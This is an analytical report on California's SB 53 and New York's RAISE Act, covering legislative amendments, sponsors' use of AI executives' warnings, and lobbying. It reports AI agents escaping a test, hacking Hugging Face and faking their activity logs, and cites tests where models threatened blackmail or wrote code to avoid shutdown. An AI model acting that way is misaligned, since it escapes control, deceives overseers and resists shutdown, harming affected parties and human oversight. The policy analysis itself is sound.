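In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a senior official from the Office of Emergency Services, said at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53's reporting rules, according to Mission Local. The office later said that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

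Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the definition clearly supports the official's view. The clause on deception is less clear. METR, which investigated the episode, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. They did so during a test of hacking ability, not one designed to provoke deception. The statute would then have required a report only if the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase it does not define.

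Wiener's July version would probably have covered the incident. It applied to any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and Hugging Face presumably had to spend money on repairs. In September the legislature limited that clause to death and bodily injury. The change, which looked technical at the time, left the state without a clear right to be told about the best-documented case so far of AI agents escaping their developer's control.

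The public learned about the break-in from OpenAI and from investigators it had invited. Those investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. An auditor with a legal mandate might not have had to accept those terms, but Wiener had removed the audit requirement. Even if he had kept it, audits would not have begun until 2030. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed their own incidents, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI then asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

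Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies' frameworks and system cards are public, but their incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Enforcing SB 53 also takes staff. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight people and about $2 million a year under an earlier version of the bill, which would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General.

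Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). SB 53 requires a company to describe its safeguards and follow that description, but sets no minimum standard for them.

Several people behind the California Report returned to the subject that month in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The paper called SB 53 "a critical first step" and argued that California still had to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents. Singer was again the lead writer, and Cuéllar, who had since moved to Anthropic, also contributed. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident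 reports it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

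## How did the RAISE Act's sponsors quote developers, and what survived to signature?

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, wrote its first draft in August 2024, while California's legislature was still debating SB 1047. He has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at the data company Palantir. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he recalled that he sent the draft to all the major developers, received their "red lines", or proposed edits, and did the same with a second draft in December. More edits came after he published the bill in March 2025, and he and Senator Andrew Gounardes amended it in May and June. The two sponsors therefore knew the developers' objections before they began quoting developers in public.

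### The sponsors' statements, June to November 2025

The Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025. In a release that day, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared powerful AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. The release cited OpenAI's finding that its newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce "a known biological threat" and was "on the cusp" of doing the same for novices.

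The finding was a test result about particular products, reported in OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, which made it better evidence than an executive's general warning. It was also less alarming than it may sound, because experts already have much of the knowledge such a task requires. Help for novices would matter more, but OpenAI was still only predicting that its models would provide it. The release also mentioned surveillance in China and scams run from Cambodia as misuses of American AI. Those harms are much smaller in scale than the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the bill addressed.

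Gounardes also used the companies' promises. In his release, he noted that many major developers had "voluntarily committed to create safety plans" and that no law required them to. He argued that a legal duty would stop companies from gaining by cutting corners. He did not repeat the claim by California's sponsors that the bill only codified existing commitments. Nathan Labenz came closer to that claim when he interviewed Bores that spring for *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and called the bill "very much in line with" what developers had promised.

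On 31 July, the RAISE Act's sponsors published a release on the New York State Senate website with the headline "Sam Altman is right: the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." Altman had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", and that he kept trying to "flash the warning lights" but "the world is not taking us seriously". The sponsors ended the release by saying that Altman and other AI leaders "are making the case for us".

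The sponsors quoted a warning from Altman, not a request for a law. They added the call to regulate themselves, along with the headline's conclusion that "We Must Pass the RAISE Act". Altman had asked Congress for licensing in 2023, so they could fairly count him as a supporter of some regulation, but he had not endorsed this bill. Former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo had accused him of hypocrisy during the fight over SB 1047, but the sponsors did not. They praised him and blamed "Big Tech and venture capitalists" in general for what they called a disinformation campaign against the RAISE Act.

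On 21 August the sponsors noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed on to the European Union's code of practice for AI models. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), they said New Yorkers had repeatedly heard that rules like those in RAISE were bad for business or impossible to follow, and that the companies' decision made clear "that was always a lie".

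The signatures are good evidence that large developers can write safety plans and carry them out, but weaker evidence about RAISE as a whole. Developers that sell in Europe have to obey the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign the code, so they may have signed only because it was the easiest way to comply. The sponsors also quoted no signatory who had called RAISE impossible. The public letters that called the bill unworkable came from trade associations and open-source advocates, and a developer's decision to sign the code doesn't show that those groups were lying.

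Bores made the harshest argument in November 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Hochul's decision. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had "failed to meet voluntary commitments" and undercut one another on safety. He wrote that developers acknowledged their models could enable engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks or a loss of human control, but that "merely acknowledging these outcomes does not prevent them".

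He attributed the failure to competition. If one company spends six months testing a model for safety and a rival spends three, the rival launches first and takes customers. The careful company then cuts its testing to three months, and both test even less in the next round. A law that binds all of them removes the advantage of testing less to launch first. RAISE would have reached nearly every serious competitor, because it covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York.

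Bores's account of the incentive is plausible, but he did not name a commitment that any of the three companies had broken, as he should have in an article whose case for a law rests on broken promises. He said only that laboratories were shortening their safety evaluations. He could have cited earlier evidence of slow compliance, such as developers' delay in giving the British AI Safety Institute the access they had promised.

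He cited New York's cybersecurity regulation as a precedent. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017 and extended data protection duties to other businesses in 2019, and "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". This counters the prediction that regulated companies will leave. It is less useful as a guide to writing the rules, because a data breach is easy to recognise afterwards, while there is no agreed test for an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

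In August the sponsors cited companies' agreements as evidence that rules were feasible. In November Bores argued that promises were not enough, citing companies' failures to keep them. The two arguments are compatible if companies break promises because of competition. But if they break them because the work is harder than they expected, the failures are also a reason to be careful about turning the promises into law.

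### The bill the legislature passed

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. The definition also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Without that clause, a company could have copied most of a covered model's abilities into a cheaper model that the law didn't cover.

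Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and let the Attorney General see a nearly complete one. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It could not deploy the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

That ban was broader than Bores suggested in November, when he said it covered models that developers' "own tests" found too dangerous. The text did not mention the developer's tests, so a court could have found the risk unreasonable even if the company's results looked reassuring. "Deploy" also included a developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the ban by letting only its staff use a dangerous model.

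*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading on LessWrong, calls the bill "centrally a transparency bill", which describes most of its clauses but not the ban. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General would still have had to persuade a judge. But SB 1047 had listed factors for a court to weigh, such as the quality of the developer's protocol, and the New York bill listed none.

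The sponsors had already removed or narrowed several provisions by June. An earlier print of the bill, also on the New York State Senate website, required an annual independent audit and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported a serious risk. The version that passed dropped the audit requirement and these protections. It also narrowed a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. Under the earlier print, it was enough that the developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the final June text, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable.

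### The case against the bill

Some of the best-known opposition concerned provisions that the sponsors removed. In a joint letter published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, R Street and other groups objected to annual audits and to fines based on a company's computing costs and number of staff. The bill that passed required no audits and set its maximum fines in dollars.

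The coalition had a better point about exemptions. The bill spared Empire AI, a computing project shared by New York's universities, and the coalition asked why the state should exempt any models if they were dangerous. The June text exempted accredited universities doing academic research, and the 2026 text exempts Empire AI by name. Both exemptions depend on who trains a model, not on what it can do. They are hard to reconcile with the sponsors' warnings, but they do not prove the coalition's claim that the rest of the law is unnecessary.

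On 10 June, two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers and researchers, told legislative leaders that the bill would effectively ban the release of large open models in New York. When a company releases a model openly, other people can download and alter it, and the company cannot monitor how they use it or withdraw it. The alliance argued that such a company could not foresee every misuse and should not be held responsible for other people's choices.

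The alliance exaggerated the liability, because the bill created no right for injured people to sue and held a developer responsible only for harm it could foresee and reasonably prevent. But the alliance was right that open models posed a practical problem. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so its developer would have had more trouble showing that a release was reasonably safe. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model could help a novice build a weapon, the developer's inability to recall it would be a reason for the ban.

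Jack Clark of Anthropic, which wanted regulation, objected to the RAISE Act. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a newsletter issue from June 2025, quotes him as having "some concerns". He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". Chamber of Progress shared the concern about smaller companies, predicting an "eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups.

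Most start-ups would never have spent $100 million on training, so the warning that the bill would drive them out was far-fetched. Clark's version was more defensible, because a young company can raise that much from investors before it has much revenue, and a first fine of up to $10 million could have seriously damaged it. He also had grounds for complaining about the definitions. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Software agents routinely take steps that nobody specifically requested, and a developer would have had three days to decide which of them met that condition.

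Bores conceded part of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. He told Tech Brew that a federal law would be best for many of these issues and that it would be bad to have "50 different rules forever". He defended state action by arguing that states can revise their laws quickly. New York passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27. He said he would consider it a failure if RAISE were still the only standard five or ten years later.

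### Leading the Future

Bores said in June that Andreessen Horowitz representatives were calling members of New York's congressional delegation to get them to speak against the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. The firm also backed the American Innovators Network, which was reportedly preparing a six-figure campaign against RAISE and other AI bills in the state.

By November, Bores was one of at least nine Democrats running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. That month Leading the Future, a super PAC, announced that he would be its first target. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* names Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as the group's backers. By February 2026 the group had raised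 more than $125 million and spent $1 million on a single advertisement against Bores. His campaign had raised $2.2 million in all of 2025.

The advertisement attacked Bores for his work at Palantir and called him a hypocrite for now demanding limits on AI. Bores replied that he had left the company over its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had given money to the super PAC.

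Through Brockman's contributions, one of OpenAI's founders was funding a campaign against a legislator who had built his case partly on another founder's warnings. The contributions were not OpenAI's and do not establish what the company thought of RAISE. Hochul was still considering the bill when the super PAC named its target, so she or legislators may have had the threat in mind. But she and the sponsors had settled the amendments before the advertisement appeared, which limits how much the money can explain about the law.

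Bores made AI a central part of his campaign. His February platform proposed independent safety testing of powerful models, which would go further than the bill he had managed to pass. He emphasized AI even though he had told The Cognitive Revolution the previous spring that it probably would not rank near the top of his constituents' concerns, but that many felt uneasy when he raised it.

### What Hochul's amendments changed

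When Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote in a memorandum, quoted by the law firm DWT, that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She did not dispute the danger, and her complaint resembled Clark's about definitions and the Reason Foundation's about unreasonable risk. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

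The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final terms. The table shows them alongside the two earlier versions.

| Provision | Earlier print, 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
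| Harm the law addresses | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Annual independent audit | Required | None | None |
| Special protection for employees | Yes | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
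| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives incident reports | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | The same division and the Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

The revenue test addresses Clark's worry about smaller companies. A start-up with high training costs and little revenue must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but the penalty clause does not apply to it. This leaves the same gap trade groups had complained about in California. The new text also drops the separate clause on distilled models.

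The ban in the June bill would have let a court decide that a release was too dangerous. The 2026 text drops the ban and, like SB 53, only holds a large developer to its own framework. "Deploy" now means only making a model available to others, but the framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally.

The 72-hour reporting deadline survived, and it is shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies to fewer events than in the June bill. The June definition would have required developers to report certain failures that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text uses California's definition, which mostly requires that someone has already died or been injured. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 would probably have been reportable under the June bill. A California official concluded that it was not reportable under SB 53, and New York's final wording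 gives little reason for a different answer.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) observes that the law closely tracks California's but differs in a few important ways. Several of those differences favour the state. California asks for a description of the company's approach, while New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company handles each subject, which makes vague promises somewhat harder to write. New York's new office must also agree to the schedule if a company wants to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months.

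The larger addition is the office. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported registration, disclosure and licensing for more capable future models. New York adopted versions of the first two but not licensing. The statement contains nothing about a model's safety, and the office has no power to refuse permission on safety grounds.

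The closing sections of the New York State Senate text also allow the office to write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask about near misses. Hochul went further in September 2026 and said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The law mentions rules about information but not about how a developer must build or control its models, so a kill switch would probably need new legislation.

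The amendments also added legislative findings, which the June bill had lacked. The findings state that the major developers have "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them disclose enough to protect the public. This appeal to developers' commitments repeats California's in nearly the same words. Even the list of AI's benefits includes wildfire forecasting, a more pressing matter in California than in New York. On the danger itself, the findings state only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, without identifying whose concern it is. They do not mention Altman, who had supplied the sponsors' headline in July, or any other executive.

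Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he had earlier matched a California law on employees' inventions exactly, and that technology companies supported his bill, even though it limited them, because it created no extra work. Something similar may have happened with RAISE. In the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍*, 張 (2026) writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then supported it after Hochul signed it. 張 gives no source for the lobbying, but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times they welcomed similar laws in two large states.

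New York began preparing to enforce the law in late 2026. The new office, DIGIT, opened its registration system in November, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). 張 reports that Hochul also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If the centre gets enough access to the models, New York will depend less on developers' accounts of what those models can do.

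In October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared before the New York City Council. According to 張, none could say clearly how great the risk of catastrophe was, and none would commit to automatically withholding a model that failed independent safety tests.

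## Did lab leaders stop warning of catastrophe in 2025, and did it affect the state bills?

The RAISE Act's sponsors built their press release of 31 July 2025 on a warning from Sam Altman. Less than three months earlier, Altman had told the US Senate that a government approval process for AI would be "disastrous". In *Transcript*, an introduction to that hearing on Tech Policy Press, Lima-Strong (2025) saw "a notable shift in posture" among some industry leaders. The shift was mainly in what executives wanted governments to do. Most kept describing dangers, and OpenAI's warnings about biological weapons became more specific.

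### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Altman's May 2023 hearing was about overseeing AI, and senators of both parties pressed him on what could go wrong. The hearing of 8 May 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race" and focused mainly on competition with China. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". The table compares his answers and adds the positions he and OpenAI took in 2026.

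| Subject | Altman, May 2023 | Altman, May 2025 | Altman and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Significant harm to the world"; biological agents, manipulation of voters, models that copy themselves | Unspecified "new risk areas"; rapid changes to jobs, loss of privacy | "Superhuman" models in "unknown waters" |
| Approval before release | A licensing agency, and tests a model would have to pass | "Disastrous" | Federal evaluation, without the power to block a release |
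| Safety standards | Government should set them | Industry should work them out first | Binding federal duties, with annual audits |
| State laws | Briefly echoed a warning about conflicting rules | A patchwork would be "quite bad" | Similar state laws until Congress acts |

Altman said "disastrous" in reply to a loaded question from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz first brought up SB 1047. He said that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of California's legislature had passed it, and that it would have created "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration". He then asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the European Union's would be. Altman did not mention SB 1047 in his answer, which was not a fair verdict on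 the bill because it contained no such process.

Altman's answer conflicts with his earlier proposal. In 2023 he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might be a long way off. In his prepared statement for the 2025 hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office". By that forecast, such systems were less than four years away, yet he no longer asked for them to be licensed.

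He also said much less about danger. In 2023 he told senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". His 2025 statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which he mentions "new risk areas" without naming any and says that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly. He was more optimistic, too. In 2023 he had said that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far vastly outweighed the risks. Two years later he extended the claim to the future, writing that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude".

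Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, he answered, "No. I think some policy is good." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. But when Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards, the other three said yes and Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He was more positive in his written answers, suggesting that NIST could advance the science of measuring what models can do.

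Altman was far clearer about state law than he had been in 2023. When Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked what a patchwork of state laws would do to American competitiveness, he said it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" and asked for one light-touch federal framework. He had not made this argument in Senate testimony before, but OpenAI had made it against SB 1047 nine months earlier.

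Schatz also asked OpenAI in writing whether it still stood by its promises. The company said it "remains committed to fulfilling" the Seoul commitments and pointed to a progress update it had published in February 2025. It said only that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development when it addressed the 2023 White House commitments. That answer does not withdraw the promises, but it would have been less useful than a yes to a legislator who wanted to argue that a law merely repeated them.

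### What Altman said elsewhere that year

Altman's public writing in 2025 was hopeful but acknowledged the risks. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the AI takeoff had begun and that society still had serious safety problems to solve, including how to make AI systems reliably act on what people want.

He was blunter on 22 July, at a Federal Reserve conference for bankers. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records his warning of "a significant impending fraud crisis", because AI could already imitate the voices that some banks accepted as proof of identity. He later described three "scary categories" of danger, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman’s worst-case AI scenario may already be here*. A hostile person or state might misuse a very powerful system, an AI might escape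 human control, or society might come to depend on systems that nobody understands. He said that people were working on the first two dangers but did not say the same about the third.

The RAISE Act's sponsors took their quotations from Altman's account of deliberate misuse. News From The States reports that he imagined a foreign adversary using superhuman AI to design a biological weapon, attack the power grid or steal from banks before anyone else had an AI capable of defending against it. KRDO, a television station, noted that the scenario could also appeal to fears in Washington that China will overtake American companies. It can therefore support either safety rules or a faster race to get the technology to the defender first. Gounardes and Bores used it to argue for safety rules, though at the Senate hearing Altman had cited competition with China as a reason for light regulation.

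In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" level of biological risk in its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2025). The company was concerned about "novice uplift", meaning that a model could enable people with little scientific training to make dangerous weapons. Heidecke added that models were not yet creating completely unknown biological threats.

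The next month OpenAI applied that level for the first time, to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes the company admitting that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated it as high-risk as a precaution. On one difficult biology test, the agent answered four out of ten questions correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI's post about its safeguards describes monitors that block suspicious biology requests and can trigger a staff review.

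This warning was better supported than anything Altman had told the Senate in 2023. OpenAI named a product, set a threshold and restricted how customers could use the system. Amodei had predicted that between July 2025 and July 2026, models might supply all the missing steps for a biological attack, and OpenAI's warning came at the start of that period. OpenAI's decision does not confirm his forecast, because the company said only that it could not rule out the system giving novices serious help.

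By October, Altman was more worried that AI would accidentally persuade people of things than that it would deliberately take over, as he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He was still warning about AI, but about a harm that neither state bill covered.

### Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

Amodei kept warning about AI's risks in 2025. In a New York Times article of 5 June, he opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and described recent tests of three companies' models. Anthropic's newest model had threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down, OpenAI's o3 had written code to prevent its own shutdown, and Google had found that a Gemini model was getting close to being able to help with cyberattacks. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he called the moratorium "far too blunt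 an instrument", and LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported that he thought AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for it. In September he put the chance of AI's future going very badly at 25 per cent.

By 2025, however, Amodei was asking less of government. In July 2023 he wanted Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release. In the 2025 article he wanted companies to disclose their safety policies and test results. He explained in a 2026 essay that Anthropic had thought transparency was the right approach "at that time" because public reports would show which risks were becoming definite, and legislators could then write precise laws against them. That order is sensible, but it differs from his 2023 proposal, which called for mandatory tests before the evidence was in. By 2026 he judged that the risks were "clearly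 here" and wanted binding rules.

The claim that lab leaders retreated fits Hassabis poorly. He signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, and in June 2025 he told CNN that he worried more about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI than about job losses. He had not proposed anything as strict as Altman's licensing agency, so he had less to withdraw. His July 2026 plan for a standards body was more detailed than anything he had asked for in 2023.

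Musk kept talking about extinction while building a frontier AI company. In February 2025, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at about 20 per cent, which he presented as fairly good odds. He was advising President Trump at the time, whose administration wanted fewer AI rules, so the change of government did not stop everyone close to it from talking about the risk.

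Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had never joined in the warnings, but in 2025 he moved slightly toward them. In a safety framework published that year, Meta promised to "stop development" of any model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce, according to a letter Sanders (2026) later sent to three chief executives. In a July 2025 essay on what he called personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

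Altman softened his warnings in one important setting, and both he and Amodei asked for less regulation than before. But a handful of quotations can't show whether the whole industry changed. Counting how often companies mentioned catastrophe in speeches, blog posts and financial filings from 2023 to 2026 would be a much better test.

### Why did they ask for less?

Politics is the most obvious explanation. Cruz opened the May hearing by complaining that Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had since cancelled, had "cast AI as dangerous", and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported that approach. A chief executive who wanted permits, power plants and chips had reason to avoid arguing with him. Altman told the committee that he had been "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks. Eleven weeks later, at the Federal Reserve, he spoke much more openly about danger, which suggests that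 the audience affected what he said. But Trump was president at both events, so the change of administration alone does not explain the difference.

China was a common justification, but it had come up before. In 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman that no system of control would work unless it dealt with China, and Altman replied that there had to be some set of controls with "global effect". In 2025 Altman instead used the rivalry with China to argue for speed and light regulation at home, perhaps because Chinese companies had come closer to the American ones. He told Cruz that it was hard to say how far ahead the United States was, but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time".

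OpenAI also had more money at stake. Altman said ChatGPT had passed 500 million users a week, and OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. In its written answers, the company said it was not yet profitable and was reorganising partly to attract capital. A licensing agency that could hold back a new model would have threatened that business far more than in 2023. This gave Altman a motive to change his position, but it doesn't show that he changed his mind for that reason.

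Altman explained his change of mind to Schatz by saying that "as I have learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far and have very bad consequences. A person can sincerely come to distrust regulators without becoming less afraid of AI, and his July remarks are consistent with that. But the change also suited his company's finances and the committee's chairman, so his testimony gives little indication of whether it was sincere.

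OpenAI's return to supporting binding rules in June 2026 does not settle the question either. The evidence of danger and the politics changed at almost the same time, after Anthropic announced Mythos that spring, and either change could explain OpenAI's shift.

### What changed for the state bills?

California's legislators relied less on warnings in 2025 and more on experiments and companies' promises. But Wiener had already preferred promises to warnings in 2024, before Altman's second appearance in the Senate. Companies had also published more test results by 2025, which gave legislators better material. Staff who could cite a report of a model threatening blackmail had less need for a sentence that executives had signed two years earlier.

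New York's sponsors never stopped citing warnings, although they also cited test results and companies' promises. Despite Altman's testimony in May, they presented him as an ally nine days after he made remarks in July that helped their case. They could have found those remarks in ordinary news reports.

Softer testimony could still have helped the bills' opponents, who could now quote the head of OpenAI calling prior approval disastrous and a patchwork of state laws quite bad. The remark about state laws was more useful to them, because SB 53 did not require government approval and RAISE's ban on dangerous releases let the developer decide first whether a release was too dangerous. That remark also supported the case for the moratorium, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously less than two months after the hearing.

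Companies could evidently resist the bills in Sacramento and Albany without first softening their language about catastrophe. Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act while continuing to warn of the danger. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when the executives' 2023 testimony was still the most recent statement on the danger from two of the leading laboratories.

Both bills still passed. New York's legislature approved RAISE five weeks after Altman testified, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September. But both laws required less than SB 1047 would have, so their passage doesn't show that warnings made no difference. Stronger warnings might have helped the sponsors keep the independent audits, but no other state passed a stricter bill amid stronger warnings that year, so there is no case to compare them with.

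Bores and the developers began bargaining over RAISE's contents in 2024, well before Altman's testimony, so the testimony can't have prompted those talks. New York's legislature had passed RAISE, and Wiener had expanded SB 53, before Altman warned of biological threats on 22 July. That warning could have influenced only the later amendments and the governors' decisions. Newsom and Hochul both acted after it, but the timing is not evidence that it influenced them.

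The labs' narrower requests for regulation may have affected the bills more than their warnings did. By 2025 Anthropic, the company most willing to accept regulation, was asking for disclosure, and both states ended up with laws that mainly require disclosure. Anthropic's support made a transparency law easier to defend than a ban would have been. However, its narrower request predates 2025, since it had already proposed a version of SB 1047 based on published protocols in July 2024, when Biden was president.

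### The warnings of 2026

By the summer of 2026 executives were describing serious danger again, but inconsistently. In late July, days after the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Altman announced that AI could now improve itself and called this "awesome for the world" (Zahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

Five weeks later he told Axios (2026) that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would now determine how fast OpenAI released them. He also said that he didn't want to go "too doomer" and that things had so far gone better than people expected. He described OpenAI's position as that of "pragmatic centrists". The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* contrasts the interview with his cheerful advice to company founders four days later. The two messages are compatible,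 but a legislator could quote either one. His statement about pacing was more useful because outsiders can check whether the company delays its releases.

People who worked for the companies went further. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that top scientists at their companies had asked the international community to create a way to pause AI development if necessary. The scientists had warned of a "real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". Sanders himself asked for an immediate pause.

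Sanders based his demand on the companies' own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards. SB 53 had also prompted an appeal to company commitments, but Sanders was asking for much more. His argument is only as strong as the evidence that a company has met its own condition for stopping, and under such promises the company decides when to stop and when to start again. Sanders cited the break-ins and the CIA head's comparison of AI models to digital nuclear weapons, but not an assessment under either company's framework. OpenAI supplied one that same month when it rated Astra "critical", but it released the model in September, presumably because it judged its safeguards good enough.

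In September, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is directly relevant to state law because SB 53 relies on developers to report honestly on their own safety work.

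Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. According to the newsletter, he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, although he thought current models posed little risk. His job gives him detailed knowledge of how models behave, but his estimate is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and it is his own rather than Anthropic's.

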